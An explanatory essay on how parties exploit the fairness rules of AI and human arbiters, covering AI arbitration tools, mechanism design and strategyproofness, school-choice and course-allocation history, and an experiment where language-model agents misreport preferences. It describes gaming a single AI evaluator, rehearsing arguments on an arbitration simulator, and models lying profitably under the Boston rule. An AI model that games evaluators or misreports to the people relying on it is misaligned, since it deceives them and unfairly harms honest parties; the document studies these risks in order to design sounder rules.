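# How a neutral AI arbiter should handle people who exploit its fairness rules

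## What a neutral AI arbiter promises and how the promises are exploited

An arbiter applies common rules to parties with conflicting interests, where a party is any person, group or firm whose interests the decision affects. Judges, referees and admissions offices are arbiters, and AI systems now do part of the same work, either alone or with a human who signs the decision. Parties accept decisions that go against them partly because the arbiter has committed in advance to treating everyone alike. These commitments, called fairness rules, include giving both sides an equal hearing, splitting a sum into equal shares, and imposing the same penalty for the same act. Much of their value is that they make the arbiter predictable, which also allows parties to plan around its decisions.

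Such systems already operate in at least three settings. In allocation, which means dividing something scarce, Australia has a government-supported chatbot that helps separating couples split their assets, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. In dispute resolution, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* drafts awards in documents-only construction cases for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. In content moderation, Community Notes attaches a user-written correction to a post on the social network X once raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

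### Two meanings of neutrality

In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association puts neutrality first among the values that make arbitration credible. The word covers two promises. Neutrality of procedure means that the arbiter applies the same rules and tests to every party, whatever the results. Neutrality of outcome means that its decisions benefit or burden the parties about equally. An arbiter can keep both promises if both sides tend to bring equally strong cases, but otherwise it may have to choose between them.

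Staff of Kleros, a company that resolves disputes through panels of online jurors, ran into the conflict in an experiment they describe in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They gave two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude model 99 complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, along with the decision rules the human jurors had used. The older version ruled for Lemon in 86% of cases and the newer one in 95%. In one complaint, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence. The older version judged the case for fraud strong and ruled for the customer. The newer one also judged Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so. It applied this view of the burden of proof to both sides, and one of the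 eleven decisions that changed was in the customer's favour.

So the newer version has a decent claim to procedural neutrality, though an imperfect one, because it also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. But its outcomes favoured the company more than the older version's did. A consumer group will call the 95% biased, and the company will point to the even-handed test in response. The 95% alone cannot settle the argument, because it might be the right figure if most of the complaints were poor, although the human jurors sided with customers more often than the newer version did.

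### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation means using a fairness rule, often while following its wording, to get a result that defeats the rule's purpose and harms others. For example, each side has the right to present evidence so that the arbiter learns what each side knows. A firm could use this right to answer a two-page complaint with two thousand pages of accurate but mostly irrelevant records. The firm has broken no rule, but the complainant lacks the means to read the reply, so the hearing is less equal.

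Ordinary advocacy differs from exploitation. An advocate picks the most favourable true facts and presents them as well as possible, and any procedure with two opposing sides depends on both doing so. Making honest use of a favourable rule isn't exploitation either, however much the user gains. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) advises public agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. Someone who gets that help is using the right to complain for its intended purpose.

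Plain cheating, such as forging evidence, breaks an existing rule, and it has become very easy. Justice Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, tested this with ChatGPT, according to Dynamic Business. He told the chatbot that he had lost his job and gave it a few basic facts. In under ten minutes, he had an application ready to file and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story". An arbiter that catches a false statement knows what to do about it, but someone who exploits the fairness rules may not have made one.

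Misreporting falls between the two. It means lying to the arbiter about one's wishes, needs or opinions to get a better result, but no document can disprove a stated wish. An arbiter therefore usually does better to remove the incentive to lie than to try to detect the lie.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018), on the law of automated scoring, offers a test that helps with the harder cases. It defines gaming as a purposeful change in behaviour that moves an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality being estimated. Strapping a fitness tracker to the dog to raise a health score is gaming, but taking up running for the same reason is not. Bambauer and Zarsky also separate altered conduct (buying carrots and never eating them) from altered inputs (a false income on a tax return), though they concede that the line is blurred and that the dog example could fall on either side.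 They use "gaming" as a neutral term that covers people with admirable motives as well as parasites. Exploitation is narrower, because it requires that someone else be made worse off.

### The promises and the exploits they invite

Most fairness rules that an arbiter might announce have a matching exploit.

- Compromise invites extreme claims, because an arbiter that looks for the middle rewards whoever starts further out. A New Zealand tenant who used AI to claim $40,000, over unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer among other things, was worth $80 to the tribunal that heard the case, as The Next Web reports; the midpoint of those two figures is about $20,000.
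- Equal hearing invites volume. If the arbiter must read everything and the opponent must answer it, a party can impose costs simply by filing more.
- Openness to argument invites skilled persuasion. An arbiter that changes its mind for good reasons may also change it for bad reasons that someone has put well, and the better advocate then wins more than the merits justify.
- Reliance on broad agreement invites faked agreement. A coordinated group, meaning accounts or people who act together while appearing to be independent, can pose as members of opposing camps and then "agree".
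- Fixed published limits invite conduct just inside them. Bambauer and Zarsky cite a privacy handbook that recommends keeping transactions below a reporting threshold, and financial firms that shop for the lightest applicable rule practise a relative of this, regulatory arbitrage.
- Equal results invite complaints of bias. If the arbiter has promised to burden two camps about equally, the camp that breaks the rules more often can hold up its longer list of penalties as proof of unfairness and press for leniency.

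The tenant's case also shows the limits of such a list. An exploit works only if the arbiter decides in the way the exploiter expects. Inflating the claim gained nothing in this case because the tribunal did not split the difference.

### What changes when the arbiter is an AI

All of these exploits work on human arbiters too, but with an AI arbiter a party can gain more from finding an exploit and can search for one more easily.

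Human assessors vary, so a party's result depends on who is judging and on what day. A machine may decide a great many cases, and at any given time it applies the same model to all of them. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that this consistency makes the machine easier to game systematically. A trick that works once will probably work in every similar case until somebody changes the model. Honest mistakes spread in the same way. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that when many legal bodies rely on one algorithm, their failures become correlated, even if that algorithm is more accurate than any alternative. Kota (2026) writes in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that a judge built on a single language model has all of that model's ways of failing and no mechanism for correcting itself.

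A single evaluator is a good target for gaming. Suppose a trick adds five points to a party's score with one evaluator and nothing with any other, while a real improvement in the party's case adds one point with every evaluator. If that one evaluator decides alone, the trick is worth five times as much as the improvement. If the arbiter instead averages the scores of ten evaluators, the trick is worth half a point and the improvement is still worth one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses a model with this structure but does not treat it as decisive. If the evaluators work separately, a party may be able to pick one and game it, so having different evaluators reduces the value of the trick only when their scores are averaged. The paper is mainly about hiring, and it concludes that a single algorithm can encourage or discourage gaming depending on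 how its designers build it.

Parties to a dispute often have a say in who judges them. The Kleros staff expect a company that knows which model version favours it to write that version into its contracts, and they recommend panels of several models as a remedy. The advice is consistent with the arithmetic, though it also resembles what Kleros already offers with human jurors.

A party with access to the model, or to a close copy, can also rehearse its arguments repeatedly, which it could not do with a human judge. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that gives a single party a non-binding decision, using the same reasoning and analysis as its AI Arbitrator. That party uploads the material for both sides, and no human arbitrator takes part. The product page, *Resolution Simulator*, lists "testing strategies" among the uses and says the tool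 can be used before, during or outside a binding arbitration. The law firm Dechert advises clients to organise submissions so that an AI can read them easily, and mentions the simulator as a way to test them.

Much of this is harmless or beneficial. A party that learns early that its case is weak may settle. But according to the American Arbitration Association, the parties in a real AI-assisted arbitration never see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The simulator gives one party an approximation of both. It is hard to say how much this helps, because the rehearsing party has to guess what its opponent will file, and a human arbitrator can still depart from the draft.

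Finally, parties have AI systems of their own. Hatcher (2026), in *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note*, expected the Fair Work Commission's workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years and attributed the growth principally to generative AI. His reasons were that dismissal claims stopped rising and falling with the labour market at about the time chatbots became popular, and that AI-written language is now widespread in applications. The Fair Work Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) reports 44,039 filings in the ten months to the end of April 2026, almost as many as the record 44,075 in the whole of the previous financial year. It also names other pressures, including more people without lawyers, tight budgets and an unusual number of major cases. It is therefore reasonable to infer that AI is the main cause of the growth, but its effect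 has not been measured.

Most of the applicants behind the surge presumably want a hearing and aren't trying to overwhelm anyone, so the surge should not be read as mass exploitation. Hatcher notes that chatbots can give them unrealistically hopeful predictions of success. Bambauer and Zarsky observe that gaming takes information, time and money, so wealthier and better educated people usually do more of it. A free drafting tool makes the process fairer by narrowing that gap. An arbiter that simply restricts AI-assisted filings will therefore hurt people who lacked the means to use the older methods.

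### The dilemma, and three ways to respond

An arbiter that ignores exploitation harms honest parties. Hatcher writes that invented or irrelevant AI-generated material can impose a significant burden of time and cost on the other parties to a case. Other honest parties wait longer for their cases to be heard. And a party that sees an opponent benefit from padding or exaggeration has a good reason to start doing the same.

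Improvising a response is not much better. If the arbiter cuts one side's page allowance halfway through a case, or discounts an argument because it seems too polished, it applies an unannounced rule to that party. The party will say that the arbiter has taken sides, and will sometimes be right, because some parties suspected of exploiting a rule are honest (these cases are false positives).

In prediction markets, people bet on events and someone must then rule on what happened. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the political economist Andrew Hall and published by the venture investor a16z crypto, describes a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that was to be settled by a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited. That looks more like tampering than exploitation, but it presents the arbiter with the same dilemma. It must either pay out based on the edit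 or set the map aside, which changes the terms after people have staked their money. Hall regards such a change as a breach of the basic bargain between a platform and its users. He proposes fixing the model and its instructions before betting opens, and accepts that traders will then learn the model's biases and allow for them in their prices. That may be tolerable in a market, where anyone can adjust a bet, but it is more troubling in a dispute because a party could use the same knowledge to adjust the evidence.

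Changing a selection measure after seeing who did well on it can be unlawful even if nobody has exploited it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which Bambauer and Zarsky discuss, the US Supreme Court held that a city had violated employment discrimination law by discarding the results of a standardised test. Keeping the rules secret has drawbacks too. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) argues that when a scoring system's fairness rule is public, advantaged applicants adapt to it until its effect reverses, and that when the rule is hidden, the system turns away people who qualify.

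The remaining responses, which the arbiter prepares in advance, are a better rule, judgement in individual cases, and sanctions. The Fair Work Commission's recent reforms involve all three.

Its new rule took effect on 20 October 2026. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) explains that everyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document, including employers, must disclose it, verify the content and make specific declarations. The rule binds both sides and shifts some of the work of checking back to the person who files. It does not limit volume, so a party can comply in full and still send far too much.

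The Fair Work Commission is piloting a case-by-case approach in which senior staff pick out suitable disputes, aim to contact the parties within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and try to resolve the matter informally. Early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way, which spares employers from answering claims that have no prospect of success. A bill introduced in the Australian parliament on 3 June 2026 goes further. *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026) describes powers to decide some matters without a hearing and to restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims from making more.

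A better rule is the easiest of the three to defend as neutral, because it binds everyone before anyone knows who will gain from it. But whoever writes it has to foresee the exploit, and the new rule may create another. Case-by-case judgement can reach conduct that no one foresaw, but it gives discretion to an arbiter whose neutrality the parties may doubt. Sanctions can deter people whom neither of the others would stop. They also do the most damage when the arbiter is wrong, because an honest party may be denied a hearing.

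## Dividing scarce resources when people misstate what they want

An arbiter that divides something scarce has to ask the parties what they want. Since it can't disprove a stated wish, it needs a rule under which no one gains by lying. In economics, a mechanism is a procedure that turns the parties' reports into a decision, and mechanism design is the study of such procedures.

### What "strategyproof" means

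A mechanism is strategyproof if no party can ever gain by misreporting. To put this exactly, let M be the mechanism, t a party's true preferences, t′ any other report the party could make, r the reports of everyone else, and u the value the party truly places on what it receives. M is strategyproof if, for every party and every choice of t, t′ and r,

u(M(t, r)) ≥ u(M(t′, r)).

The word "every" makes the definition demanding. Honesty must be at least as good as any lie, even when the other parties lie, and even for a party that has seen all their reports. The definition covers only a party acting alone, so two parties who coordinate their reports may still gain.

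Some strategyproof rules are trivial. If an arbiter gives each of two parties half of everything, whatever they say, neither can gain by lying. But this rule also never gives each party more of what that party prefers. It is harder to determine how far an arbiter can take people's wishes into account before they can benefit from lying.

The best-known limit is a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It applies to rules that pick one outcome from voters' rankings without using chance, when at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank the outcomes in any order. Every such rule either is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins, or sometimes lets a voter do better by misstating their ranking.

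The theorem depends on all of these conditions. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. A rule that adopts the favourite of a randomly drawn voter is also strategyproof, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it uses chance. Dividing goods falls outside the theorem too, because each party is assumed to care only about its own share and to prefer more to less, which rules out some rankings of the outcomes. The theorem therefore leaves room for fair, strategyproof division, though later results show that the room is small.

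### A lie that pays

Suppose A and B are to share two goods, X and Y, which the arbiter can divide in any proportion. Each party reports its values by assigning 100 points across the goods. A's true values are 70 for X and 30 for Y, and B's are 50 and 50. The arbiter picks the split that maximises the product of the two parties' reported values for their shares.

This rule, known as proportional fairness, is a serious candidate. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) describes it as the standard way to share bandwidth in computer networks, and places it between the extremes of maximising total value and helping only the worst-off party.

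If both parties are honest, A gets all of X, worth 70, and B gets all of Y, worth 50. The product of these values is 3,500. Moving a fraction d of X from A to B would give A 70(1 − d) and B 50(1 + d), and the product would fall to 3,500(1 − d²). Moving some of Y to A would also lower the product.

Now let B report b points for X and 100 − b for Y, where b is between 50 and 70. A still has the stronger relative preference for X, so B keeps all of Y, and the arbiter only has to decide what fraction x of X goes to A. A's value is 70x. B's reported value is b(1 − x) + (100 − b), which simplifies to 100 − bx. The product 70x(100 − bx) is largest at x = 50/b.

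- If B reports 60/40, x is 5/6. A gets 70 × 5/6 = 58.3. B gets a sixth of X and all of Y, truly worth 50/6 + 50 = 58.3.
- If B reports 70/30, x is 5/7. A gets 70 × 5/7 = 50. B gets two sevenths of X and all of Y, truly worth 100/7 + 50 = 64.3.

| B's report (X/Y) | A's true value | B's true value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 (honest) | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| 60/40 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 116.7 |
| 70/30 | 50 | 64.3 | 114.3 |
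| 80/20 | 50 | 35.7 | 85.7 |

If B reports exactly 70/30, the two reports are identical and several splits tie, so B gets 64.3 only if the arbiter breaks the tie by giving B all of Y. B can avoid relying on the tie-break by reporting 69/31, which yields 63.8.

The lie works because B pretends to care about the good that A wants most, and the arbiter compensates B for giving it up. A loses 20 points and B gains about 14. But B can exaggerate too much, as the last row shows. If B reports 80/20, the arbiter concludes that B wants X even more than A does and gives B five sevenths of X and nothing else, which leaves B well below the honest result. So B needs a good guess at what A will report to choose the best lie.

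The damage to A is also limited. Proportional fairness gives an honest party at least an equal share by its own valuation, whatever the other party reports. With two parties, that is half of its total points. A is already at that minimum in the third row, so B can't push A any lower.

### Why fairness and truthfulness conflict

Charging the parties for what they take would help a good deal. Cole and colleagues describe payments as the most versatile tool for making mechanisms truthful, meaning strategyproof. But an arbiter that assigns school places, or divides computing time among teams in one company, usually can't charge.

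Cole and colleagues' Partial Allocation mechanism withholds part of each party's share instead of charging money. It first computes the proportionally fair split. For each party, it then calculates how well the others would do if that party were absent, gives the party only a fraction of its fair bundle, and discards the rest. When the parties have equal weight, that fraction is the product of the others' values with the party present, divided by the same product with the party absent. A party therefore loses more of its bundle the more its presence reduces the others' values.

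In the example, B's value would rise from 50 to 100 if A were absent, so A keeps half of X, worth 35. A's value would rise from 70 to 100 without B, so B keeps 70% of Y, also worth 35. If B now reports 60/40, B's bundle is truly worth 58.3, as before. But A's value drops to 58.3, so B keeps only 58.3% of the bundle, worth 34.0, which is slightly less than the 35 B gets by reporting truthfully.

The mechanism leaves the two parties with 70 points between them instead of 120. In general, it guarantees each party at least 1/e, or about 0.368, of its proportionally fair value, and at least half when there are two parties with equal weight. No truthful mechanism can do much better. Cole and colleagues prove that with n parties, none can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n) of the proportionally fair value. This limit is three quarters for two parties and falls towards one half as n grows.

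The proof considers a case where each party badly wants one particular item and there is also a large stock of ordinary items. Under proportional fairness, a party with no favourite would get the whole ordinary stock, because the others are content with their favourites. This tempts anyone with a favourite to pretend to have none. A truthful mechanism has to give honest parties at least as much as they would get by pretending. If it guaranteed more than the ceiling, the shares it had to give them would add up to more than there is to share.

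With only two parties, an arbiter seems to have little reason to use the Partial Allocation mechanism. Equal division is also truthful and guarantees each party half of the proportionally fair value, and in the example it gives both parties 50 instead of 35. The mechanism is more useful with many parties who want different things. Equal division among ten might leave someone with only a tenth of the proportionally fair value, while the Partial Allocation mechanism guarantees everyone more than a third.

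#### Goods that cannot be cut

The problem is worse when the items, such as houses and cars, can't be divided. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2018) describes every truthful mechanism that gives out all the items between two parties without chance, assuming that a party's values for the items add up. All of these mechanisms are built from two operations. In one, a party chooses a bundle from a fixed menu and the other party gets the rest. In the other, the arbiter assigns each party some items, then makes swaps from a fixed list when both parties gain.

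Under any such mechanism, each item therefore has one party who "controls" it, meaning that party gets the item whenever it reports valuing the item more than all the others combined, no matter what the other party reports. Suppose A controls a car. A values the car at 10 points and each of nine paintings at 1 point, while B values the car at a million points and each painting at 1. A truthful mechanism must give A the car, which leaves B with at most 9 of its 1,000,009 points. Giving the car to B and the paintings to A would have left A with 9 of its 19 points, nearly half. No truthful mechanism of this kind can guarantee a rough approximation of equal shares.

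Researchers have therefore tried weaker standards. One is envy-freeness up to one item, which means that any envy you feel would disappear if you removed a single item from the other party's bundle. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) explains that taking turns to pick meets this standard. But turn-taking isn't truthful, because a party can gain by taking a contested item first and saving a favourite that nobody else wants for later. With five or more items, no truthful mechanism meets the standard.

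Another weaker standard is the maximin share, the value you could secure by dividing the items into one bundle per party and receiving the worst bundle. For two parties and ten items, the best guarantee a truthful mechanism can give is one fifth of that share. The mechanism that achieves it lets one party take a single favourite item and gives the other party everything else, which few separating couples would accept as fair.

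An arbiter that must also avoid waste has even fewer options. A division is Pareto efficient if no other division would help one party without hurting another. Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues (2023), in *Getting More by Knowing Less*, start from the known result that, for two parties, the only truthful, chance-free mechanism that is always Pareto efficient is serial dictatorship, in which one party takes everything it values and the other gets the leftovers. They show that somewhat weaker notions of efficiency don't help, even when each item can have only three possible values to a party.

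### Ways out, and what they cost

All of these impossibility results assume something that an arbiter might be able to give up.

The arbiter can draw the allocation from a lottery designed so that honesty maximises each party's average result. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) describes such a lottery, in which every possible draw also gives each party a minimum fraction of its maximin share. That fraction is a third for two parties and shrinks slowly as the number of parties grows. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) guarantees at least a sixth for any number of parties. By the papers' formulas, the newer guarantee is better only with 32 or more parties, so it matters more for a large allocation system than for a divorce. The incentive for honesty also assumes that parties care about their average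 result. Someone who can't risk a bad draw may still see a reason to misstate what they want.

The arbiter can ask for less information. If the parties can only say yes or no to each item, they have fewer ways to exaggerate, and truthful mechanisms other than serial dictatorship become available. But the arbiter no longer learns how strongly anyone feels. In the two-goods example, A and B would both say yes to both goods, so the arbiter could not tell that A should have X.

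An arbiter can rely on the parties' ignorance of each other. Gkatzelis and colleagues require only that honesty give a party the best result on average, given what it believes the others will report. Under that standard, a variant of turn-taking is truthful and envy-free up to one item for any number of parties. But the beliefs have to be "neutral", which roughly means that a party thinks the others are equally likely to rank the goods in any order. People choosing schools or courses know which ones are popular, so their beliefs aren't neutral. Gkatzelis and colleagues also prove that, for indivisible goods, maximising the product of values stays open to manipulation even under a simple neutral belief. An arbiter could try to preserve the parties' ignorance by keeping past reports confidential, though secrecy has its own drawbacks.

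The arbiter can settle for rules that are not obviously manipulable. A lie is "obvious" if its best case is better than the best case of honesty, or its worst case is better than the worst case of honesty. Gkatzelis and colleagues cite work showing that a mechanism can meet this standard while being Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one item. The two-goods rule fails the test because an honest B gets exactly 50 whatever A reports, and some lies can bring more. The standard protects against people who reason in best and worst cases, as a busy parent may. It offers much less protection against a party with software that can search thousands of possible reports.

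Finally, the arbiter can let people play strategically and check that the result is fair anyway. Gkatzelis and colleagues report that under turn-taking, if everyone chooses their best strategy given what the others do (an equilibrium), the outcome is envy-free up to one item by their true values. But this result assumes that everyone plays well, and the evidence from Boston is that they don't.

### What happened in schools, courses and computing clusters

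Until 2005, Boston assigned children to public schools by a rule designed to give as many as possible their first choice. Families ranked up to five schools. Each school began by admitting children who had ranked it first. Siblings of current pupils and children living nearby had priority, and a lottery broke ties. Schools with places left then considered children who had ranked them second, and so on. A child rejected by a popular first choice could find their second choice already full of children who had ranked it first.

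Some parents understood this. The school district's guide advised parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" for a better chance at their first choice. One organised parents' group told members either to put a less crowded school first or to gamble on a popular school and pick a safe second choice.

In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) wanted to know how many families failed to follow such advice. They could not observe families' preferences, so they looked for a choice that would be a mistake under any preferences. A school is overdemanded if more children rank it first than it has places. Nobody who ranks such a school second can get in, so a family that ranks overdemanded schools first and second wastes its second choice.

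Of the 15,135 students in the analysis, 2,910 (19%) made this mistake, and 782 of those (about 27%) ended up with no assignment. Sixty-three of them would have got a school on their list if they had left out the second overdemanded school.

Sixty-three children out of 15,135 is about 0.4%, but this figure covers only one kind of error and one kind of harm. It leaves out families who cautiously gave up on a popular school that would have taken them, who may well be more numerous. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also argued from this pattern that the old rule was unfair because it favoured families who knew how to game it over families who didn't. This argument was critical in the Boston School Committee's decision to change the rule in July 2005.

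The replacement, deferred acceptance, also begins with every child applying to a first choice, but each school holds its highest-priority applicants only provisionally. A rejected child applies to the next school on the list. That school uses priority alone to compare the new applicant with those it is holding, so it may drop one of them. Places become final only when the applications stop. Applying to a first choice therefore doesn't reduce a child's chance at the second, so it is safe to rank schools honestly. The 2006 paper argues for this change but does not measure its effects.

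Deferred acceptance also has a drawback. Because it respects priorities, it can leave two children each with a place the other would prefer. According to Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, about 5% of students in New York City's version could have attended a school they ranked higher.

#### Harvard's course draft

Harvard Business School made the opposite trade-off. It allocated courses by a draft: students submitted rankings, and a computer picked one course at a time for each student over several rounds, reversing the order between rounds. Students had a reason to move popular courses up their lists and leave unpopular ones for later. In a web appendix (2011) to their study of the draft, Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon show that a student who moves an unpopular course down the list risks little. The student gets either exactly the same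 courses or one of the courses that moved up in place of one from further down.

*The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2012) uses unusually good data, which include both the rankings students submitted and their true preferences. It finds that students manipulated the draft and that this caused significant welfare losses. Students were still better off than they would have been under random serial dictatorship, the standard strategyproof alternative, in which students come up in random order and each chooses an entire schedule at once.

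Budish and Cantillon attribute the poor result to "callousness". A student near the front of the queue fills their last slot with a course that barely interests them, and someone at the back loses a course they badly wanted. In the draft, the last student has already picked one or two favourites by the time the first student fills that slot. This problem arises only when each person receives several things, so it isn't a reason to avoid a random queue when assigning one school place or one flat per person. Budish and Cantillon also designed a new draft to reduce the losses from strategic play, which suggests that the options aren't limited to a gameable rule and a strategyproof one.

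People can misstate their preferences even when they are trying to report them honestly. Budish and Kessler (2015), in *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?*, ran the experiment that led the Wharton School to change its course allocation. They worried that students might not be able to describe their preferences accurately enough for a sophisticated mechanism to use. A strategyproof mechanism removes the motive to lie, but it doesn't help someone who can't put numbers on forty courses.

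#### Computing clusters

Engineers who share computers have also gamed the sharing rules. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues, who introduced a rule called Dominant Resource Fairness in 2011, described a Yahoo! user who noticed that the slots for one stage of data processing were crowded. The user rewrote jobs to do the same work in the slots for a different stage. Another search company reserved machines for users who kept them busy, so users added infinite loops to their code.

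Dominant Resource Fairness identifies the resource each user needs the largest share of, and equalises those shares across users. For example, suppose users A and B share a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The rule gives A enough for three tasks and B enough for two, so A has two thirds of the memory and B has two thirds of the processors. If A falsely claims to need 2 processors per task, the rule gives A enough for only 2.25 tasks, because part of A's allocation is now processors that its tasks can't use.

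Under Dominant Resource Fairness, users cannot gain by misstating their needs when jobs require resources in fixed proportions, which is often a reasonable description of computing. Cole and colleagues note that the rule's designers would have preferred one equivalent to proportional fairness, but gave it up because users could game it. They also cite later work that found Dominant Resource Fairness performs poorly on efficiency.

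### When a language model does the reporting

People often misreport even when they have nothing to gain. In laboratory experiments with deferred acceptance, typically only 30% to 70% of participants report honestly, according to Hoshino and colleagues. So people may report less honestly under a strategyproof rule than theory predicts. That could change if parties have AI agents report for them.

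Hoshino and colleagues tested this in small simulated markets where five applicants ranked five places. A language model played each applicant and was given everyone's full preferences, which makes cheating easiest. They ran 100 trials for each combination of five mechanisms, five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries). The models were GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

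Under random serial dictatorship, the models reported their preferences honestly 99% to 100% of the time. Under deferred acceptance, they averaged 95% on the two sets of preferences that had a comparable human experiment, while people averaged about 55%. The models lied by far the most under the old Boston rule, and lying often got them a better place.

The other two mechanisms fit the theory less well. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance reruns the procedure after removing applications that blocked someone else without helping the applicant. It isn't strategyproof, yet the models were honest 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for people, and many of their lies backfired. Top trading cycles, in which applicants trade their priorities, is strategyproof, but Gemini lied more often under it than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, with honesty rates mostly between 70% and 90%. The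 models were also less honest when the same problem was presented as a job market than when it was about schools or nurseries.

Language models seem to follow simple incentives more closely than people do, whether the incentive favours honesty or lying. Some of that may be memory, since the models sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy unprompted, presumably from textbooks. An unfamiliar rule might therefore get less honest reports at first. The two models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might find the profitable lies that they missed. An arbiter that relies on a rule being too complicated to game is therefore taking a growing risk.

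### Choosing a rule

The arbiter should compare rules by the results each would produce with the parties it will actually face. Harvard's experience shows that it shouldn't reject a rule simply because people can game it, but it also shouldn't judge such a rule by how well it would work if everyone were honest.

The arbiter should probably start with whether each party receives one thing or a bundle. If everyone gets one thing, strategyproof rules such as deferred acceptance or a random queue give up fairly little, so there is usually no good reason to risk using another kind. If everyone gets a bundle, the known strategyproof rules can be very unfair or wasteful, and a draft or a proportional split may serve people better even if some of them lie.

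When all parties are about equally good at gaming a rule, much of the harm is wasted effort and a poorer overall result. But if only some are good at it, the rule moves resources from the naive to the sophisticated, and an arbiter that has promised to treat people alike should be willing to give up a good deal of efficiency to prevent that. Giving everyone the same AI agent might narrow the gap. Just making sure everyone has some agent would not be enough, because different models lied at different rates in the matching experiment.

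*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) compares a rule that assumes honest reports with what happens when people report strategically. In its simulations, the loss is greatest when the resource is moderately scarce, probably because people don't need to exaggerate when there is plenty for everyone and gain little by it when there is almost nothing. An arbiter that can redesign only some of its rules could begin with those for moderately scarce resources.

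Another useful test is how badly a rule can leave an honest party. In the two-goods example, proportional fairness leaves A with 50 and B with 64.3 after B's best lie. Equal division gives them 50 each, and the Partial Allocation mechanism gives them 35 each. On those figures, proportional fairness is the best of the three for B and ties with equal division for A, even though it can be gamed. A may still resent losing 20 points to a liar, and an arbiter whose authority depends on being seen as fair can't dismiss that. But the case for replacing a rule is much stronger if it guarantees no such minimum to honest parties, as with a Boston family left without any school.

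Before adopting a rule, an arbiter can have several language models try to game it, using realistic preferences and full information about the other parties. If the models find a lie that helps the liar, the parties' own agents probably will too. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the rule is safe, since the models in the matching experiment missed some of these lies. For an allocation that will run thousands of times, a proof that lying never helps the liar is worth some loss of efficiency.

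## Settling disputes without rewarding extreme claims

In a dispute over money, one party wants to receive more and the other wants to pay less, and the arbiter has to work out what figure would be fair. The figures the parties propose could help, because each side has information about the case that the arbiter lacks, but only if neither side gains much by exaggerating.

### Why splitting the difference is exploitable

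An arbiter that splits the difference awards (c + r)/2, where c is the claimant's figure and r is the respondent's. Each dollar the claimant adds to its figure raises the award by fifty cents, and each dollar the respondent subtracts lowers it by the same amount, so either party can always gain by exaggerating more. If both privately think 100 is fair, the claimant may still ask for 300 while the respondent offers nothing. The award will then be 150, which is above 100 only because the claimant exaggerated more.

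Giving the midpoint less weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the midpoint counts for a fifth of the award and the arbiter's own view for the rest, claiming an extra dollar still raises the award by ten cents. An AI arbiter might give the midpoint weight by accident if it reads the parties' figures before working out its own and drifts towards them.

The rule also discourages settlement, because if a party makes a concession in negotiations, the arbiter may later split the difference from the lower figure. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) calls this the "chilling effect" of conventional arbitration, in which the arbiter can choose any award.

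Researchers disagree about whether human arbitrators split the difference between the parties' claims. Bloom's *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* found that they tend to, with virtually no sign that they refer systematically to the facts, although much of the variation in awards remained unexplained. Bolton and Katok's *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (1998) cites substantial evidence against this view. Henry Farber pointed out in 1981 that awards would also fall between the two claims if the parties first guessed the award and then set their claims on either side of it. In that case the expected award would determine the claims, and exaggerating would gain nothing. The designer of an AI arbiter can test whether claims influence its awards by changing one party's figure, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the award changes.

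### How final-offer arbitration works

In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed a different rule, final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one figure and the arbiter must choose one of the two. Major League Baseball has used it for salary disputes since the 1970s, and several US states use it to set the pay of police and firefighters, who may not strike. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reports that the United States has also used the method since 2022 to settle disputes over out-of-network medical bills.

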